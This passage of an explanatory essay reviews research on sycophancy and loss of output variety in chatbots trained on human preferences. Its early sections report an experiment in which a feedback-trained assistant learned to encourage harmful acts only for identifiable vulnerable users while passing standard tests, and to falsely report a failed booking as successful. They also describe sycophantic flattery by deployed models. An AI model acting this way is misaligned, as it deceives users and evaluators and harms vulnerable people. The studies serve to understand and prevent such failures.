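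Before release, the new version did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, so it had to weigh this vague concern against favourable results, and it released the version. It later called this "the wrong call" and said that it would block future releases over such concerns even when user tests looked good. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

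Five months before the update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) produced similar behaviour in an experiment, described in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 assistant whose safety training made it behave well in almost all their tests. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. The researchers trained the assistant to give more replies like those rated thumbs-up and fewer like those rated thumbs-down, then repeated the cycle.

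Within a few rounds, the assistant encouraged simulated users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence, if those users rewarded encouragement. In another test, it tried to book tickets with a tool that returned an error. Users disliked hearing about errors and could not see the tool, so the assistant learned to say that the booking had succeeded.

In the most worrying version, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The assistant learned to recognise them from background details and encouraged only them, giving everyone else sensible advice. Training can produce this behaviour even when few users reward it, provided the model can tell who they are. Suppose encouraging a bad habit earns +1 from the vulnerable 2% and −1 from everyone else. If the model cannot tell users apart, encouragement earns −0.96 on average, and training eliminates it. A model that can tell them apart earns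 the full +1 by encouraging only the vulnerable group, and avoids the −1 from everyone else. The same is true of the formula for ideal preference training, because the best reply to each context depends only on the rewards in that context.

Williams and colleagues found that mixing in standard safety data, even as three-quarters of the training examples, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking test, however, this filtering taught the assistant to try a subtler tactic than lying about the booking, which was to talk users out of the trip, for example by mentioning the weather.

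Standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy often showed no change after the training. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the assistant's scores were the same as before. These tests use general questions, and the assistant misbehaved only when the conversation contained signs of a vulnerable user.

The study's main weakness is that its users were simulated, with instructions that made some of them reward bad advice. The background details also described the vulnerable users as gullible or dependent, though Williams and colleagues report that the result held without such explicit labels. They admit that one of their four settings, where users who take a harmful step then have a good experience, is unrealistic. The experiment therefore shows what training on approval can produce if some users reward harm, but not how many real users do so.

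Later work with real people suggests that many reward at least the milder forms of sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, a 2025 paper, found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 50% more than people did, even when the users described deceiving or manipulating someone. Sycophancy also made people trust the models more, so developers have little commercial reason to reduce it, and training on users' feedback can strengthen it.

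*Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) calls sycophancy a predictable result of preference labels that reward affirmation, because the model learns to treat comforting someone and agreeing with them as the same thing. Preference training probably explains part of sycophancy, but it may not be the only source. Williams and colleagues note that nobody had clearly established how much sycophancy comes from reinforcement learning and how much from the original training text. The Reddit replies to offensive comments show that a model can learn some tendency to agree from likelihood training alone.

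Giving more weight to long-term satisfaction, as OpenAI planned, should reduce flattery that people tire of and advice they come to regret. It would help less when a user keeps trusting a sycophantic model, because that user may stay satisfied.

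## Loss of variety in chatbots trained on human preferences

Current assistants seldom give the short, noncommittal replies that made earlier chatbots dull, but they can be dull because they repeat themselves. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a chatbot that answers five requests in a row for a coffee joke with the same one, about a coffee that filed a police report because it got mugged. When Zhang and colleagues asked Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT for a coffee joke, all three told the same one.

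Unlike "That's nice", the coffee joke fits only one kind of request, and someone hearing it for the first time may well laugh. But the model gives too few different replies to that request. Researchers call this mode collapse, because the model's output shrinks towards its most probable reply, the mode. Once a few replies have nearly all the probability, even sampling gives little variety.

### Why ratings do not penalise sameness

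A rater who compares two jokes about coffee can judge which is funnier but can't see how many people have received each one. A joke therefore gets the same reward whether the model tells it once in a thousand requests or every time. Unless training penalises the model for departing from its original behaviour, the average reward is highest when the model always gives the top-scoring reply, even if other replies score almost as well.

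Suppose two jokes start out equally probable and one scores 0.1 higher. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, people prefer the higher-scoring joke only 52.5% of the time. With a KL penalty of weight $\beta$, the ideal model tells it $e^{0.1/\beta}$ times as often as the other, which is 2.7 times when $\beta$ is 0.1 and 22,000 times when $\beta$ is 0.01.

A lead that small could easily come from an error in the reward model. Jiang and colleagues found that reward models' scores matched people's ratings less well when the replies were similar in quality. If people like two replies equally but the reward model scores one higher, training still favours that one.

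Raters can notice sameness if they see enough of a model's output. Annotators were able to flag recurring stock phrases in Meta's AI characters because they looked across conversations.

### A taste for familiar text

Zhang and colleagues argue that the raters themselves are part of the cause. Psychologists have found that people tend to like things they have met before, and to judge statements that are easy to process as truer. If raters favour familiar text for such reasons, the reward has two parts:

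$$r(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha \log p(y)$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is how good the reply really is, $p$ is the model before preference training, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the taste for familiar text. The log-probability stands in for familiarity, since the model learned from a vast amount of human writing. The ideal preference-trained model multiplies $p(y)$ by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$. Since $e^{(\alpha/\beta)\log p(y)}$ equals $p(y)^{\alpha/\beta}$, the result is

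$$q_+(y) \;\propto\; p(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{\,r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}$$

The last factor is the same for all equally good replies, so among them training raises each original probability to the power $1+\alpha/\beta$ and rescales. This is the same as applying to whole replies a temperature of $\beta/(\alpha+\beta)$, which is below 1 whenever $\alpha$ is positive.

Suppose a model knows four coffee jokes that are equally good apart from their familiarity, and $\alpha$ is 0.1.

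| | Before training | β = 0.1 (power 2) | β = 0.025 (power 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police report joke | 40% | 53% | 79% |
| Latte joke | 30% | 30% | 19% |
| Espresso joke | 20% | 13% | 2.5% |
| Cold brew joke | 10% | 3% | 0.1% |
| Chance that two requests get the same joke | 30% | 39% | 66% |

The police report joke starts out four times as probable as the cold brew joke. It becomes 16 times as probable with the stronger penalty and about 1,000 times as probable with the weaker one, although neither joke is better.

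To estimate $\alpha$, *Verbalized Sampling* uses HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness rating and measured how strongly a higher log-probability per token was associated with a higher helpfulness rating. The estimate was 0.57 using probabilities from one base model (a model with only pre-training) and 0.65 using another, each ±0.07. On the Bradley–Terry scale, 0.57 would mean that people choose an answer 64% of the time if its tokens are typically 2.7 times as probable as the other answer's.

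This is good evidence that raters favour probable text among equally correct answers, but weaker evidence that they favour it because it is familiar, since clear, well-organised writing is also easier to predict. The model's replies would become less varied in either case, but if the predictable answers are clearer, the raters are not biased.

The estimate is also hard to convert into an amount of narrowing, because the derivation uses the log-probability of a whole reply, while the estimate uses the average per token. For a reply of 100 tokens, 0.57 per unit of the average is 0.0057 per unit of the total, so with $\beta$ at 0.1 the power would be about 1.06 instead of 6.7. For a 15-token joke, it would be about 1.4. A taste for familiar text therefore probably contributes to mode collapse, especially in short replies, but the estimate doesn't establish the "central role" that the paper gives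 it.

### When the variety disappears

In 2023, Kirk, Mediratta and others found that reinforcement learning from human feedback made a model's answers less varied, both for a single prompt and across different prompts. Later studies have compared models at several stages of training to find where variety is lost.

West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, tested Llama 3.1 before and after four kinds of further training. They asked each version 1,500 times for a random whole number from 0 to 10. Meta's own instruction-trained version answered 7 most of the time. The base model also gave 7 more often than any other number, but its answers were spread far more evenly. Further training seems to have exaggerated an existing bias, as raising the probabilities to a power greater than 1 would.

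The models also played two games against a program that used their move probabilities to counter their most likely move. The table shows wins minus losses, in percentage points, for the 70-billion-parameter versions. Tulu is a set of training methods developed outside Meta.

| | Rock paper scissors | Hide and seek |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random play | 0 | 71.4 |
| Base model | −15.0 | 51.0 |
| Tulu, imitation of example replies | −21.3 | 6.2 |
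| Tulu, DPO | −34.0 | −30.2 |
| Tulu, all stages | −33.6 | −33.6 |
| Meta's instruction-trained version | −50.1 | −38.0 |

Imitating example replies made the model more predictable, and preference training made it more predictable still. The hide and seek games measure predictability without anyone having to judge whether two replies are alike.

West and Potts also held poetry contests on four topics, with five poems from each of three models. In every contest, the base model wrote the poem judged most original and a preference-trained model wrote the one judged most pleasant. Across poems, people's overall preference had a correlation of 0.34 with pleasantness and −0.08 with originality. Judging by this small sample, a reward based on preference would encourage pleasant poems but do almost nothing to encourage original ones.

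Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, were better able to separate the stages because the developers of the open model Olmo 3 released a version from each stage. They compared 13 versions with seven billion parameters on 15 tasks, drawing 16 answers to each prompt and measuring how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety.

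| | Imitation | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (trained to reason first) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The largest loss of variety came from imitation, which is ordinary likelihood training. The Think model's 2.3 million examples came from two other models, and a model that accurately copies two similar models will have little variety. The Instruct model started from the narrowed Think model but imitated a broader mix of sources and recovered a median of 40% of the lost variety. DPO then removed much of the recovered variety.

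On a story-writing task, the Think model's score for varied vocabulary rose from 0.23 to 0.80, but its score for varied meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Its 16 stories were about as varied as 2.6 completely different ones, down from 6.9 for the base model. Even so, a language model acting as judge picked its stories over the base model's more than 97% of the time.

### Data, optimiser or penalty

The Olmo results suggest that the training data is a major cause, because models trained with the same sequence of methods lost variety at different stages depending on the examples. However, the Instruct model was built on the Think model, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the data. Some of the Instruct model's preference pairs also came from GPT models' judgements, so the loss of variety under DPO cannot all be due to human taste.

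Both models ended with about the same variety. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the data determines when and how sharply variety falls, and that developers would have to change the training objective to raise the final level. That is plausible, but two related models are weak evidence for a common final level.

The training method also affects how much variety a model loses. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that DPO does more damage to a model that still has variety, because it lowers the probability of replies that were already less likely, and a model with little variety would rarely give those anyway. This fits the 23-point loss in the Instruct model and the 4-point loss in the Think model.

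The role of the KL penalty is more disputed. In the formula, a stronger penalty preserves variety, and two replies with equal rewards keep their original relative odds. But Karouzos and colleagues cite 2026 work by GX-Chen and others, who argue that training with a KL penalty favours a distribution with a single peak by design. Both can be true, because when the penalty is weak (a small $\beta$), a reply with even a modestly higher reward gets almost all the probability.

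Olmo's reinforcement learning stage had no KL penalty, and it slightly increased variety in one model and slightly reduced it in the other. The models that had only reinforcement learning, also without a penalty, kept 93% of their variety. However, they had skipped imitation and were much less accurate, getting 50% to 61% of school maths problems right, against 93% for the Think model. Removing the penalty evidently doesn't have to cause a collapse in variety, but these results don't show that removing it prevents one.

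### What reward models add to people's tastes

Reward models can also favour features that people do not want. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested five such features: length, structure such as lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. The researchers used a language model to make pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the researchers compared the majority's choice with the answer that each of four reward models scored higher.

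The reward models' choices differed from the majority of people's on 39.4% of pairs on average, and on more than half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness. Across the five features, having more of a feature had a correlation of −0.12 with being chosen by people and +0.36 with being chosen by a reward model. Lists were an exception, since people favoured them almost as much as the reward models did. The reward models chose flattering answers about as often as people did, but general-purpose language models acting as judges chose them about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

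Some of these habits probably came from the training data. When only one of two answers in the data had a list-like structure, people chose it 65.5% of the time. For jargon the figure was only 54.4%, so the reward models seem to have turned a slight tendency into a strong one.

A vague answer that touches on many points is perhaps the closest modern equivalent of "I don't know". In one example from the study, someone asks about exercise and is told that it "supports health, and enhances well-being". All four reward models were trained on the same preference dataset, so chatbots trained with them could develop the same tendencies, though Bharadwaj and colleagues did not train chatbots to test this.

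They tried to correct the reward models with extra examples in which the answer with the unwanted feature lost. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. Disagreement fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 points for jargon, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The correction evidently doesn't suit features that people often like.

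### How alike different models are

The loss of variety from preference training might matter less if each company's chatbot gave different replies. To find out whether they do, Jiang and colleagues gave 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models and collected 50 responses to each request from every model. They used another model to turn each response into a list of numbers, then compared the lists to score how similar the responses were, with 1 as the highest score. For 79% of model and request pairs, the average similarity between the model's own responses was above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' responses ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen wrote the same motto for a self-help page: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

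In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) question how much these scores mean. Jiang and colleagues had compared them with the scores for responses to unrelated requests, which are only about 0.1. But any two answers to the same request share a topic and usually a style. When Schaeffer and colleagues compared answers that expressed different ideas, such as one describing time as a river and another describing it as a thief, the median similarity was still 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of pairs scored above 0.8. The original study's pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so there is still some convergence, but much less than Jiang and colleagues' comparison suggests.

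In the original study's best-known example, models were asked for a metaphor about time, and their responses appeared to form two groups, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues labelled 2,150 responses from 43 of the models. The river appeared in 90.2% of them and weaving in 3.3%, and many rarer ideas made up the rest. Time was among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried. A revised version of the original paper describes the groups more cautiously, as two regions visible in a simplified plot.

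A 90% share for one metaphor is still a striking lack of variety. But the river is one of the oldest human metaphors for time, so people might choose it very often too. Neither study compares the models with people. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human responses but suspected that most of the submissions came from AI. Jiang and colleagues also didn't test the models before and after preference training, so their results show how alike the models are but not why.

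### Why a higher temperature does not restore variety

Raising the sampling temperature mostly fails to restore the variety lost in preference training, although it should work if that training acted exactly like a low temperature. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains why, using tests on 14 models. In one example, GPT-5.5 repeatedly answered "Valparaíso, Chile" when asked for a random city.

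They identify two faults in the models' token probabilities. The first is in their order, since some tokens that could begin a good reply rank below others that would ruin it. Top-k, nucleus and min-p sampling must therefore either exclude good tokens or include bad ones. The second is in the shape of the distribution, where a few tokens have most of the probability and the rest is spread over a long tail of good and bad tokens. A higher temperature gives the whole tail more probability, but much of the increase goes to bad tokens because there are so many of them.

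Asking a model to name a random US state separates errors in how it ranks tokens from errors in the shape of its probability distribution. Llama 3.1 8B could produce every state evenly and without errors when a program kept exactly as many top-ranked tokens as there were valid ones. The model had therefore ranked the valid tokens first, and only the shape was wrong. Ordinary cut-offs did worse because they are set without information about how many tokens are valid.

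The loss of variety compounds as a reply gets longer. Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove this for an idealised case where valid tokens rank above invalid ones and probability falls by a constant factor with each step down the ranking. As the required share of valid replies approaches 100%, the effective share of possible replies that the model uses falls by at least half with each open choice, so after ten such choices it is below one in 1,000.

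They also tested a filter that used a judge's labels to keep only good tokens for the first two steps of a reply. It gave a variety score of 0.40, against 0.33 for top-k and 0.29 for min-p, with at least 80% of replies valid. The scores varied widely between prompts, so the advantage is uncertain, but the result suggests that cut-offs such as top-k and min-p exclude usable replies.

The study's definition of ideal variety makes every valid reply equally likely. This suits a request for a random state but is strange for conversation, where people say some things far more often than others. A model that exactly matched the distribution of people's replies to "I just got a puppy" would fall short of this ideal. The study also does not establish whether pre-training, imitation or preference training causes the faults.

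### Asking for several replies

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, verbalized sampling, changes the prompt instead of the temperature. For example, the model has to write five jokes about coffee and give a probability for each. A request for one joke has the same most probable answer every time, but the most probable list of five contains several different jokes. A program can then pick one at random and send only that one.

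They compared this with direct requests and plain requests for a list. The computed scores, averaged over several models, measure differences in meaning from 0 to 100. People rated pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| | Direct request | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems, computed | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories, computed | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
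| Jokes, computed | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |
| Poems, people | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories, people | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes, people | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

Computed variety scores rose by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. For jokes, a plain list achieved nearly all of the improvement. For poems and stories, people noticed little benefit from a plain list and more from one with probabilities. Both kinds of list lowered quality somewhat, though less in larger models. Asking the larger models to reason first avoided the loss.

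*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found less benefit from mentioning probabilities in the request. It measured how much of the range of possible answers GPT-4o covered when allowed up to 50 answers. When the request was in the user's message, GPT-4o covered 89.8% if asked simply for all the answers and 84.3% if the request also mentioned probabilities. When the request was in the system prompt, which holds standing instructions, the figures were 68.1% and 68.6%. The placement of the request made a much larger difference than the mention of probabilities.

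*Verbalized Sampling* also tests models on dialogue, by having them play people who are being persuaded to give to charity. At each turn the model proposed several replies and the program chose one. This brought the donations closer to those in 200 real conversations. GPT-4.1 did about as well as a small model trained on such conversations, although its language was still more complex than people's.

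Simpler changes to the prompt help less reliably. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five prompts, including ones that asked for originality or told the model to avoid clichés. With the strongest prompt, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of classifiable responses. But the number of different ideas did not rise significantly, and the share of responses too unclear to classify roughly doubled.

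### Training for variety

A more direct remedy is to make the reward for a reply depend on the model's other replies. *Sample What You Say* (Arabi, Smith and Yadav, 2026) shows that this takes some care. The small instruction-tuned model in the study could usually describe a probability distribution correctly but not sample from it. For a coin that should land heads 0.5% of the time, it gave "Heads" a probability of 67.8%. The best change to prompting or decoding removed only 19% of the error across the study's tests.

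A common reinforcement learning method, GRPO, draws a group of replies and rewards each according to how far its score exceeds the group's average. Scoring the whole group for variety fails, because every reply gets the same score and none exceeds the average. Arabi and colleagues instead give each reply its own score:

$$A(y) = 2\,\bigl(t(y) - f(y)\bigr)$$

Here $t(y)$ is how often the reply should occur and $f(y)$ is its share of the other replies in the group. Suppose a fair coin comes up heads in four of five draws. For each head, three of the other four draws are also heads, so it scores 2 × (0.5 − 0.75) = −0.5. The single tail scores 2 × (0.5 − 0) = 1, so training makes tails more likely. After training on many such tasks, the model's probability of heads for the biased coin fell from 67.8% to 4.1%, which is still about eight times the correct value.

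The method needs a target frequency and a way to decide when two replies are the same. A conversation about a puppy doesn't come with either, as a coin flip does. Arabi and colleagues' 2025 method, GAPO, avoids specifying a target by penalising each reply for the share of the group that matches it, which in effect sets equal frequency as the target. It still needs a test for sameness, and a poor test could reward five wordings of one joke as if they were different replies.

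*Forty Shades of Blue* takes another approach with MODA, which trains one model for both quality and variety. The model learns to behave differently depending on a numbered token in its input, so developers don't have to write a personality for each number. A program could vary the number between conversations. Karouzos and colleagues list other methods, which add a minimum level of entropy to training or replace the usual KL penalty with one that works in the opposite direction. They themselves advise developers who want variety to collect example replies from more than two teachers.

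### Where sameness does no harm

When a question has one right answer, much of the lost variety consists of wrong answers. On school maths problems, the Olmo base model was right 56% of the time and the Think model 93%, so the base model's answers varied partly because many were wrong. Karouzos and colleagues measured how much of the loss remained when they counted only correct answers. Less than 10% remained on one set of programming problems, 38% on another, and 57% to 64% on maths. On a test that required following precise format instructions, 83% remained, so most of the variety lost there was among acceptable answers.

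Giving similar replies can also be desirable in conversation. A chatbot should give much the same advice to everyone who says they have stopped taking their heart pills because they feel fine. Variety would only help if the usual advice were bad.

Losing variety is a disadvantage when the usual answer is wrong. Drawing many answers and taking the most common one can improve accuracy, but while this raised the base model's maths score by 24 points, it raised the Think model's by only 0.4. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit popular misconceptions, taking the most common of 16 answers made every model less accurate, because the answers repeated the same misconception.
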